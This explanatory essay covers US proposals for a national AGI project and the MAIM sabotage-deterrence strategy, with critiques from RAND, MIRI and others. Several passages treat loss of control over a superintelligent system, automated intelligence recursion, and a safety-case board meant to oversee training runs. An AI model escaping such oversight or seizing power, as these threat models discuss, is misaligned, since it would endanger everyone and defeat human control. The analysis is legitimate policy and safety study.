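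### What the USCC asked for

Five months later, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar idea its first recommendation. It asked Congress to establish and fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and named two steps.

The first step was to give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies "and others." Congress normally provides money a year at a time, and few companies would build a data center for the government with only one year of funding promised.

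The second was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Orders rated DO go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX go ahead of both. If a factory can build 100 large transformers a year and has already sold all of them, a DX order for 30 would push 30 of the other customers' transformers into the following year. The Pentagon keeps the DX rating for a handful of programs, such as the Navy's new nuclear-missile submarines.

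A DX rating is useful because it is rare. An AI "ecosystem" could include chips, servers, cooling equipment and power lines, and if most chip orders carried the rating, it would no longer put a buyer ahead of most others.

The recommendation has no budget, deadline, lead agency or safety requirement. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that they had more or less left the method to the executive branch, though he thought the government would have to contract with AI companies. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks along the way and said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. That preference doesn't address the worry that nobody would be able to control AGI. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was more concerned about American complacency than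 about a lack of regulation.

### Was China racing?

The commissioners argued in the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, that some technologies reward whoever develops them first, and that a lead in these would tip the balance of power and bring economic benefits far into the century. Kuiken applied this argument to AGI at a hearing on the report. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first.

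Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI."

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report's 793 pages for support for Helberg's claim and found none. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg didn't reply to Lovely's request for comment.

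Lovely also looked at China's national AI plan of 2017, which American officials often cite because it aims for world leadership by 2030. The plan's target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. He put that at about $190 billion and compared it with a forecast of $827 billion for the global market in 2030. The target fits a government that wanted a big, successful industry, and it doesn't suggest that the government expected a machine to transform the world economy. But the plan came out five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted by 2024.

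He also found technical mistakes, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a sentence that called OpenAI a model. These suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, though they don't refute the recommendation. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had dozens.

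Lovely said he wasn't claiming that China had no such program, only that the commission hadn't shown that it did. Kuiken's reply, in effect, is that waiting for proof would be a mistake. He told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time and shouldn't count on its intelligence agencies for a warning. This is reasonable up to a point when dealing with a dangerous rival, but it would justify a race no matter what China was doing, because a lack of evidence would be taken as a sign of good concealment.

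Later evidence has mostly gone against Helberg, at least if he meant the Chinese state. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who were more interested in using AI. Some Chinese companies do want AGI. DeepSeek has long described it as its aim, and in February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called it his company's main objective in AI. Chinese companies were therefore racing to build AGI, as American ones were, but there is no good public evidence that China had a state project like the Manhattan Project.

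A month after the USCC's report, Philip Zelikow, a historian and former State Department official, proposed a different approach. He wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Jason Matheny and Eric Schmidt. They wanted the government to be able to assess the worst AI threats itself, instead of depending on companies to judge their own products, and to prepare defenses with allies. Their plan is government-centered, but a government could carry it out without entering a race to build AGI.

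### Three ways to organize a project

"Manhattan Project" can describe very different arrangements:

| | Full nationalization | Public-private consortium | Contracts with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers? | The government | A joint venture | The companies |
| Who owns the models? | The government | The venture | The companies, unless a contract says otherwise |
| How can officials stop unsafe work? | By giving an order | By using a veto in the venture | By withholding approval or payment |
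| What is most likely to go wrong? | The best researchers leave | Rivals refuse to share what they know | Officials depend on what the companies tell them |

Nationalization offers the most control and is the hardest to carry out. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the government takes, and the leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the government bought their buildings, chips and models, it couldn't force the researchers to stay.

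Aschenbrenner expected something closer to a consortium, in which the companies, the cloud providers and the government form a joint venture. A modest precedent is Sematech, which 14 American chip companies set up in 1987 with some funding from the Defense Department. Its members worked together on manufacturing methods but kept competing on products. Members of an AGI consortium, however, would have to share the knowledge they compete on, and the consortium would probably need an exemption from antitrust law.

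The USCC's proposal belongs in the last column. Kuiken defended it by pointing out that the original Manhattan Project was also a set of contracts with industry. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford and Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, but the government owned both sites and an Army general, Leslie Groves, was in charge of the project. AI companies own their laboratories and models and have plenty of other customers, so a contract alone would give Washington much less control than Groves had.

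Under any of these designs, someone would need the power to say no. One proposal is a civilian board that decides whether work may proceed on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In an AGI project the process might work like this:

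1. Before a large training run, or before giving a model new powers, the developers write down what could go wrong and why they believe it won't.
2. Reviewers with security clearances, who don't report to the project's director, look for holes in the argument and run their own tests.
3. The board approves the work, rejects it or attaches conditions.
4. The people who control the data center don't start the run without the board's approval.
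5. If later tests contradict the safety case, the approval lapses.

The fourth step makes the safety case binding. If the project's director can start the run without the board's approval, the board is only giving advice. The history of nuclear power suggests that the board's members should not also be responsible for beating China. In 1946 Congress transferred the atomic program from the Army to a commission of five civilians, but it later made that commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Critics complained that the commission put promotion ahead of regulation, and in 1974 Congress separated the two jobs.

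A deeper problem is that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a system that is smarter than its reviewers. An honest board might have to reject every application, and a president in the middle of a race probably would not tolerate that for long.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend about 14 times as much, $500 billion, on data centers over four years. In 1942 only a government could pay for an atomic bomb, and hardly anyone else had a reason to. Investors already pay for AI, so the argument for a national project has to rest on control and security.

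Secrecy would be harder for an AGI project than it was for the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom had no idea what they were making, and Soviet spies got into it anyway. In August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union exploded a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. But the stolen design was useless without plutonium, which took years to make. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief wouldn't need to train the model again, but would need a lot of chips to run it at scale, so the export controls would still matter.

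The leaders of a secret project would also have to decide whether to sell its models to the public. AI companies fund part of their research through such sales. If the project kept the best models classified, the government would have to replace that income, and people outside the project would know less about what AI could do.

In the 1940s the government recruited physicists from universities, where many were eager to help defeat Hitler. Today's AI experts work for companies that pay them far more than a federal agency can, and many are foreign. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, found that in 2022 about as many top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. Security clearance requirements would exclude some foreign researchers, and those who went home would take their knowledge with them.

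The Manhattan Project physicists also knew they had succeeded when their test device exploded in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. AGI has no equivalent test. Lovely pointed out that the USCC's definition sets two different standards, matching people and surpassing the best of them, so it isn't clear which would count as success. Without a clear endpoint, the people running a program can always ask for more time and money.

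Even clearly winning the race to the atomic bomb didn't give the United States the kind of advantage Aschenbrenner had in mind. It was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it failed to prevent communist takeovers in Eastern Europe or the Soviet blockade of Berlin. He could reply that it had few bombs at first and that superintelligence would be useful for far more than destroying cities. That may be right, but it would make the bomb a poor precedent for his most important premise.

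The wartime race for the atomic bomb was also partly imaginary. American scientists feared a German bomb, but in late 1944 an intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from having one. The Manhattan Project continued, though one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left.

### The Manhattan trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman criticized the case for racing to build superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*, published soon after the USCC's report. They accept, for the sake of argument, the assumptions that make racing look sensible, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue, for three reasons, that these assumptions also make racing self-defeating.

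If China's leaders believe that an American superintelligence would leave them defenseless, they have a strong motive to attack before it is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues raised the same objection to a Manhattan Project. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Whoever commanded the system could also use it at home, where courts and elections would be no better protected than a foreign army, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

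Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, and people often mistake this for a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is easiest to see with numbers. These are invented, and higher is better for the country making the choice:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |

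In the prisoner's dilemma, a country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Promises to hold back are worthless because both sides would gain by breaking them. In the trust dilemma, winning the race scores only 2, because the winner might still lose control of its AI or its own government. Each country would therefore prefer to hold back if the other does too.

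If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, or when *p* is above one half. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If losing the race were worse than the zero in the table suggests, the government would need to be surer. Verification, such as counting chips and inspecting data centers, matters so much because a government needs this confidence to hold back.

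Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner can reject the payoff of 2. If American engineers can probably control superintelligence, winning is worth more than mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Aschenbrenner was fairly optimistic about control, although he admitted that the problem was unsolved. Someone could also drop the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage. The race then becomes less dangerous but also much less urgent, so a crash program is hard to justify. An argument that appears to be about China therefore depends heavily on the technical question of how difficult it is to control superintelligence.

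Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives a similar list of ways a US national project could fail. The project could lose control of its AI. Rivals could go to war to stop it. Terrorists or hostile states could obtain and misuse its models, and the people in charge could use them to seize lasting power. To succeed, the project must avoid all four. If it had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each one, and the risks were independent, its chance of success would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The 80 percent is again an invented figure, and the risks aren't independent, because rushing makes most of them worse at once. The international halt that the paper proposes instead also needs several things to go right, beginning with agreement between China and the United States.

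### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, assumed that somebody will build AGI and considered whether one Western project would be better than several competing companies. They looked at racing, concentration of power and security, and tentatively opposed a single project.

Merging the American AI companies into one federal project would end the race among them. Today a company that pauses to fix a safety problem may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and a single project could pause without that risk. The merger would also give foreign governments one party to negotiate with. But it might make the race with China worse. Chinese leaders can see OpenAI and Google as companies chasing profits. They would have difficulty seeing a federal program openly meant to reach AGI first that way,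 and they might respond with a program of their own.

The security case for a single government project is less clear-cut than Aschenbrenner made it sound. One project has fewer buildings and people to protect, and soldiers and intelligence agencies to help protect them. But it is also the most valuable target in the world, and a single theft could take everything. The government's record of keeping secrets is mixed, as Los Alamos showed. A government can instead give companies intelligence about the spies targeting them, check their employees' backgrounds and set minimum standards. That could deliver much of the benefit while leaving several companies in existence, but it would be slower, and people who expect AGI within two years may feel they don't have time.

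Forethought's researchers worried most that a single project would concentrate power. When there are several developers, each limits the others. Customers can leave, a rival can expose an exaggerated safety claim, and an employee who is asked to do something terrible can quit and work elsewhere. A single project would remove those limits just as its product became most powerful.

Supporters of a national project reply that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This is a serious point, which the War on the Rocks commentary on unelected company heads also made. But a national project would hand company heads' decisions to a president who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons, and voters would have trouble judging a classified program. Whether the state would be more accountable than the companies depends on things the USCC's two steps don't mention, such as who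 sits on the board, what Congress gets to see and whether an employee can safely report a problem.

### What happened to the USCC's request

A year later, the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) made 28 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners considered the most important. Nine of those ten are public, and none of them is for a program to build AGI. The other, second on the list, is in a classified annex. The public text describes it only as relating to "U.S.-China advanced technology competition," so it may or may not be a new version of the earlier AGI program.

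The commissioners' big public technology goal was "Quantum First" by 2030. They asked Congress for significant funding to gain an advantage in quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations that ordinary computers can't. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) described the request as a sweeping initiative to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI. The quantum proposal was more specific than the AGI program had been, with a deadline, three fields of use (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science) and a new software institute.

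The USCC wrote that it "presumes" China is racing toward quantum computers that can break codes and is probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had defended the AGI program with similar reasoning, but this time the commissioners said openly that they were making an assumption.

Their public proposals on AI in 2025 dealt mainly with chips and robotics. Besides the plan to rent chips to Chinese customers, they wanted a task force on robots and other autonomous systems, chaired by the national security adviser, that would report within 180 days. That same month, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

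By March 2026, the commission's researchers were describing a different kind of competition. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts, but it is about the data that Chinese factories produce when they use AI. The paper warns that China could build an industrial advantage even if the chip controls succeed, because open models need less computing power to use. This kind of competition has no end point at which one country wins, and a crash program to build AGI would do little to counter the use of AI in Chinese factories.

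Kuiken moved in this direction. In August 2026, when he was vice chair, the commission published a report on how China collects and trades data. He said its most important recommendation was for Congress to create a national data strategy and study how the government could treat data as an economic asset, according to 观察者网, citing Reuters.

The USCC's annual report of November 18, 2026, devoted one chapter to how China turns data into "assets and ammunition" and another to its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia counted 30 recommendations, including an American data initiative to coordinate how federal agencies manage their data. The report also recommended security reviews of Chinese open-weight models used in critical infrastructure, national security work and systems that hold sensitive personal data. Any permits would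 expire. Sellers of advanced AI chips would have to show that sales to China didn't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed.

Radio Free Asia didn't mention an AGI program, but it described only some of the 30 recommendations, so the others could include a version of it. The classified recommendation from 2025 could also have been about the program. Still, the program was the commission's first recommendation in 2024. By 2026 it had at least lost that prominence, and the commissioner who proposed it was calling for a data strategy instead.

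## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, proposed in 2025

Four months after the USCC asked Congress for an AGI program, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that China would sabotage any such program before it could succeed. They expected any capable government to do the same to a rival that came close to superintelligence, and wanted the United States to base its policy on that expectation. They called the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

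### How the strategy works

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. With Schmidt, they divided their strategy into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is aimed at rival states. Nonproliferation is meant to keep both chips and model weights from terrorists, because a capable model could help someone design a virus or attack a power grid. Competitiveness covers a country's own strength, including its ability to make chips at home if a war cut off supplies from Taiwan. In a later essay for the RAND Corporation, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls MAIM the linchpin of the whole approach.

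The case for MAIM begins with a country that fully automates its AI research, as Aschenbrenner had predicted. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion, because each generation of AI would build the next with little human involvement. If the country keeps control of the result, it may soon have weapons that nobody else can match, perhaps including some that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. If it loses control, the runaway system endangers everyone, including countries that took no part in the race. A rival government has a reason to stop the project in either case, so it doesn't need to predict which will happen.

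Promises of good behavior would do little to calm such a rival. Hendrycks made this point again in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics that he wrote with Adam Khoja, a colleague at his center. They argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, from April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubted that superintelligence would bring dominance. They wrote that China was only about six months behind, could probably steal American models, and could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, to take an invented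 figure, a six-month head start would be worth five years of progress at the old speed. This reply addresses the six-month gap but not the nuclear weapons. Even a very capable attacker might miss a few dozen warheads, which would be enough to deter most governments.

In response to a recursion, intelligence agencies would first spy on the project to learn what it was doing. If they didn't like what they found, their government could sabotage it in secret, then turn to open cyberattacks, and physically strike the data centers as a last resort. Beyond that, it could threaten things unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. It gives the other side several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures work before trying harsher ones.

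Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are already vulnerable enough for the threat of sabotage to work. To keep it from ending in war, they want governments to tell one another what they would do at each step of an escalation and to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary uses of AI. Companies would build large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Better cyberweapons would give leaders options short of missiles. States would also open their data centers to some form of inspection, possibly with AI tools that check what the chips are doing without exposing trade secrets.

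Hendrycks and colleagues think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would undermine this deterrence, since China would not quietly accept either permanent inferiority or a serious risk of human extinction. The project would need enormous data centers, which give off a lot of heat and are hard to hide, and Washington would reveal their importance by announcing a bid for monopoly. China and Russia can strike any building in the United States, whereas Germany and Japan had no means of attacking Los Alamos in 1944.

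### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM combines a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that states will sabotage threatening projects, or credibly threaten to, and that the leading country will slow down. The normative claim is that this is the safest realistic arrangement and that governments should strengthen it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell which claim the paper was making, and a commenter who defended MAIM under their essay agreed that it could have been clearer.

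A strategist could accept either claim without the other. One might expect Chinese sabotage and want the United States to defend against it. Another might think a MAIM standoff would be safer than a race but doubt that China would ever act.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later broke the descriptive claim into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gave his own probability for each:

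1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show how an argument's conclusion can be unlikely even when each step is more likely than not. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more confident, describing MAIM as the situation that AI superpowers are already in.

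According to Delaney, the normative claim depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely engineers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much better or worse sharing the future with China would be than American dominance. People who disagree about these will want opposite policies. Someone who favors MAIM should want exposed data centers and only moderate security, while someone who favors an American lead should want fortified data centers and a promise of severe retaliation.

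### When sabotage is worth the risk

A simple rule shows what a government would have to weigh. The rule and its numbers are an illustration made up for this purpose, and none of the writers on MAIM uses them. A government sabotages a rival's project when

s × p × L > C + e × W

- *s* is the chance that the sabotage works.
- *p* is the chance, as the government sees it, that the project will bring the rival dominance.
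- *L* is the loss the government would then suffer.
- *C* is the cost of the sabotage itself.
- *e* is the chance that the sabotage leads to war.
- *W* is the cost of that war.

Suppose *s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.3, *L* = 100, *C* = 5, *e* = 0.1 and *W* = 60. The left side is 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15, and the right side is 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11, so the government attacks. If it thinks *p* is 0.2, the left side falls to 10 and it does not attack. With the other values unchanged, it attacks only if it thinks *p* is above 0.22.

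Because *p* is only a belief, a spy's report or a chief executive's boastful speech could raise it from 0.2 to 0.3 even if the rival's project had not changed.

Suppose the government can't tell whether its rival has started a recursion, which would put *p* at 0.5, or is only improving ordinary products, which would put *p* at 0.1. If it considers these equally likely, its average *p* is 0.3, so it attacks, for an average gain of 15 − 11 = 4. An inspection would let it attack only if it found a recursion. The left side would then be 25, so the government would gain 25 − 11 = 14 half the time and nothing the other half, or 7 on average. Inspections therefore help even the saboteur, and they spare a rival that is only improving its products from a pointless attack.

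Inspections also make it harder to hide a recursion. A rival that wasn't running one would usually want to prove it, so a refusal would be some evidence of a recursion, though a government might also refuse inspection in order to protect military secrets.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made MAD work and found that MAIM either lacks them or may lack them. Five of them matter most here:

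| | Nuclear attack under MAD | Bid for dominance under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a response? | A launch, which is a single clear event | Progress beyond a point that nobody has fixed |
| Can the other side see it? | Usually, and in time to react | Perhaps not, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| Would the response work? | Almost certainly | Nobody knows |
| Could the owner lose control of the weapon? | It is very unlikely | It is plausible |
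| Do both sides understand the rules? | Yes | Not yet |

The other two features are that a country can tell who attacked it and that its weapons will survive an attack so it can strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja object that these are standards for retaliation, while MAIM relies on preemption. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, which never depended on Iran attacking first. They also say a project's owner has reason to fear sabotage even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

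They are right about both features. But preemption makes the first three rows of the table more important, because a country that strikes first has to judge from incomplete evidence what a rival might be able to do next year, rather than respond to something terrible that it knows has happened.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas stability under MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first and each expecting the other to do so.

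A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), expresses another difference as a formula. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes worthwhile only when the prize for winning reaches

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is a fixed loss from acting. With invented values of 2 for *I*, 100 for *D* and 0.5 for π, the prize must be worth at least 104 to justify a strike. Doubling *D* to 200 raises that threshold to 204, so more destructive weapons make both sides more cautious.

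In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the severity of a possible disaster, *D*, doesn't affect whether a country waits. Waiting makes the country no safer, because its rival may cause the same catastrophe. MAIM would add a penalty that the model lacks, since a country that went ahead could lose its project. Whether that penalty is large enough to make countries wait depends on how well sabotage works.

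### Seeing a rival's progress

Three RAND researchers published the earliest detailed critique on March 13, 2025, about a week after the original paper. In their commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that governments would struggle to know when a rival's AI had become dangerous. They wrote that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia."

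In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argued that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress and that doing so reliably is harder than its authors admit. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so he published this criticism of his own idea.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work, explains why even good spies might not be enough. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a finished model can improve considerably when they give it new tools or further training. A foreign agency would therefore be trying to learn something that the developers themselves don't know.

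Abecassis also found the argument circular. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only with those inspections. To get around this, Abecassis thought, a state might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which is close to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology, and security at most AI laboratories is so weak that a capable state can learn a great deal. They expect deterrence to give governments a reason to adopt inspections and verify where chips are.

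This mostly answers the point about circularity for now, because states can start with espionage and use what they learn to press for inspections. That approach would stop working if laboratories became much more secure. Even with better access, states would still face the problem that developers themselves can't predict what a model will do.

Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders share this skepticism, their *p* could stay low even if their intelligence is accurate, and they might realize the danger only after the United States had pulled ahead.

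### Drawing a red line

A red line is an action that a government says it will not tolerate. Wildeford and Delaney raised the problem of "salami slicing," as did MIRI. In salami slicing, a country approaches a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, a developer might let AI do 20 percent of its research one year, 30 percent the next and 40 percent the year after. A rival that tolerated 30 percent would find it hard to explain why 31 percent justified a war.

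Abecassis thought moving the line earlier would also be hard, at least if the line depended on what a model could do. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so a line that prevented dangerous research would also block a lot of ordinary progress, which MAIM is supposed to allow.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the original paper does name a red line: a huge fleet of AI systems that design the next generation without human help. They don't think the line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States could answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They accept that some terms, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful.

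The analogy shows that deterrence can work without an exact threshold, but it doesn't solve the salami problem. Everyone would know that a blackout had happened and would only have to judge whether it was serious enough to warrant a response. Delaney also cites Russian aircraft near NATO countries, which are deterred although nobody has said exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but a plane crossing a border is a distinct event too. The automation of research may have no comparable moment, and a company could deny that it had crossed the line, even to its own government.

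Timing is also disputed. Abecassis worried that a recursion could finish before another country identified it and reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it turns out to be shorter, they said, inspections would at least let states agree on earlier red lines.

MIRI prefers to start with lines drawn earlier in AI development. Abecassis suggests limits on making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centers, since these are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. American chip rules already use similar numerical limits. But this approach would mean deterring countries from developing advanced AI in the first place, which would delay its benefits for everyone.

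### Whether sabotage would only delay a project

Rehman and colleagues at RAND also questioned whether the threat would persuade any government to stop. They pointed out that a government that gives up its AI project loses about as much as it would lose to sabotage. If sabotage works half the time, as in the earlier illustration, going ahead gives a government an even chance of keeping a project it would certainly lose by stopping. Going ahead is therefore the better choice unless an attack would do much more harm than losing the project.

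Abecassis doubted that sabotage would destroy a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an earlier one if something goes wrong. He also cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. It probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and spread among more owners.

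MIRI reports evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments in an imagined crisis. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development on both sides but never stopped it. He calls this a limited sample. Players who know that a game will end in an afternoon may also take more risks than real leaders would.

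A delay is also less valuable to the saboteur than a permanent stop. If successful sabotage prevented only 60 percent of the expected loss, the left side of the earlier inequality would fall from 15 to 9, below the 11 on the right side, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival never gives up. The threat would push that rival toward less dangerous methods than a recursion and force it to spend money and time on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning, other states would know that its intentions were hostile and could "justifiably consider sober next steps."

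This reply defends a more modest version of MAIM, in which sabotage slows a race instead of preventing it. A slower race may well be worth having, and Delaney counts a six-month delay as success. But the objection was that the risk of losing a project wouldn't deter a government from starting one, and the only real answer to that is the "sober next steps," which presumably means greater force. Abecassis had warned that if governments can't reliably stop a project by attacking it, they will be tempted to threaten harm to the country as a whole, and that such threats are much more likely to end in war.

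### Dispersed and fortified data centers

MAIM also depends on AI projects staying easy to attack. Wildeford and Delaney expected developers to train models across many sites or move data centers underground if the stakes were high enough. Mazarr thinks the threat already lacks credibility, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

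Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Protecting them properly would take years and leave less money for research, so a country that tried might fall behind. This is a good answer for the next few years, which is about all they claim. They hope MAIM will hold for "some years" until governments can build something easier to verify.

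The end of that period could be more dangerous than the beginning. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, governments could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

The earlier example shows why. If better defenses cut the chance of successful covert sabotage from 0.5 to 0.1, the left side would be at most 10, even if the government were certain that its rival would achieve dominance, so sabotage would never be worth trying. If a missile strike had an 80 percent chance of success but a 40 percent chance of starting a war, and the other values stayed the same, the right side would be 5 + 0.4 × 60 = 29, and the government would strike once *p* passed 0.36. It would wait longer than before, but the strike would be four times as likely to start a war as covert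 sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their projects too heavily. That is hard to reconcile with their plan for nonproliferation, which requires protecting model weights from theft. A laboratory would have to keep out terrorists while remaining vulnerable to foreign intelligence agencies. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is designed to stop the most capable states. Stopping short of that level might work, but the weaker defenses could also let in a thief working for someone worse than a foreign government.

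### Strikes that start wars

Rehman and colleagues thought the worst feature of MAIM was that two nuclear powers would permanently threaten to attack each other over evidence neither could be sure of. They wrote that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive."

Wildeford and Delaney considered the same danger from the saboteur's point of view. In a 2018 review of its nuclear policy, the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the original example, doubling *e* to 0.2 raises the right side from 11 to 17, above the 15 on the left, so sabotage is no longer worthwhile. A country that wanted to race could therefore defeat MAIM by promising to retaliate.

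Existing norms also favor that country, because governments regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data center as an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this reverses the aggressor and the defender, because a country that seeks total dominance is acting coercively and its rivals would be acting in self-defense. They expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say the race to superintelligence creates the danger of a mistaken attack, and that clear warnings and agreed steps would make such an attack less likely.

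The reply is probably right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM, but a critic can agree and still think a public threat makes the race more dangerous. Warnings could prevent a misunderstanding, or they could push a leader who had promised to act into doing so to avoid looking weak. The reply doesn't show which effect would be larger.

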